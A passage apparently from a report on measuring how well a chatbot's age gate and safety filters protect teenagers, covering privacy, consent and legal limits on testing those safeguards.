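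Measuring the gate's miss rate therefore requires data from real minors. A company could start with teenagers who gave their true birthdates, hide those birthdates from the gate and see how many it classifies as minors. This needs no new data and exposes nobody to harmful content, but it leaves out teenagers who lie about their age. To include them, the company would have to ask a sample of users with adult birthdates to prove their age. That brings back the privacy objection, and the users who lied would be the least likely to agree.

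Estimating *a* among the minors whom the gate actually misses is harder still, because it requires their real requests, which may include messages about sex, self-harm or family problems. Families would have to consent to a study that collects these requests, and a teenager who uses ChatGPT secretly is unlikely to ask a parent for permission. A company could instead replay stored requests automatically and keep only the totals, but the graders' errors would then be harder to check.

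Some material is off limits even for simulated tests. Ersoz and colleagues filtered out explicit sexual material that would have been unlawful to store. An ordinary test team can check whether the system refuses a written request for sexual images of children before it generates anything, but the team can't lawfully produce the images to see whether the final filter would stop them.
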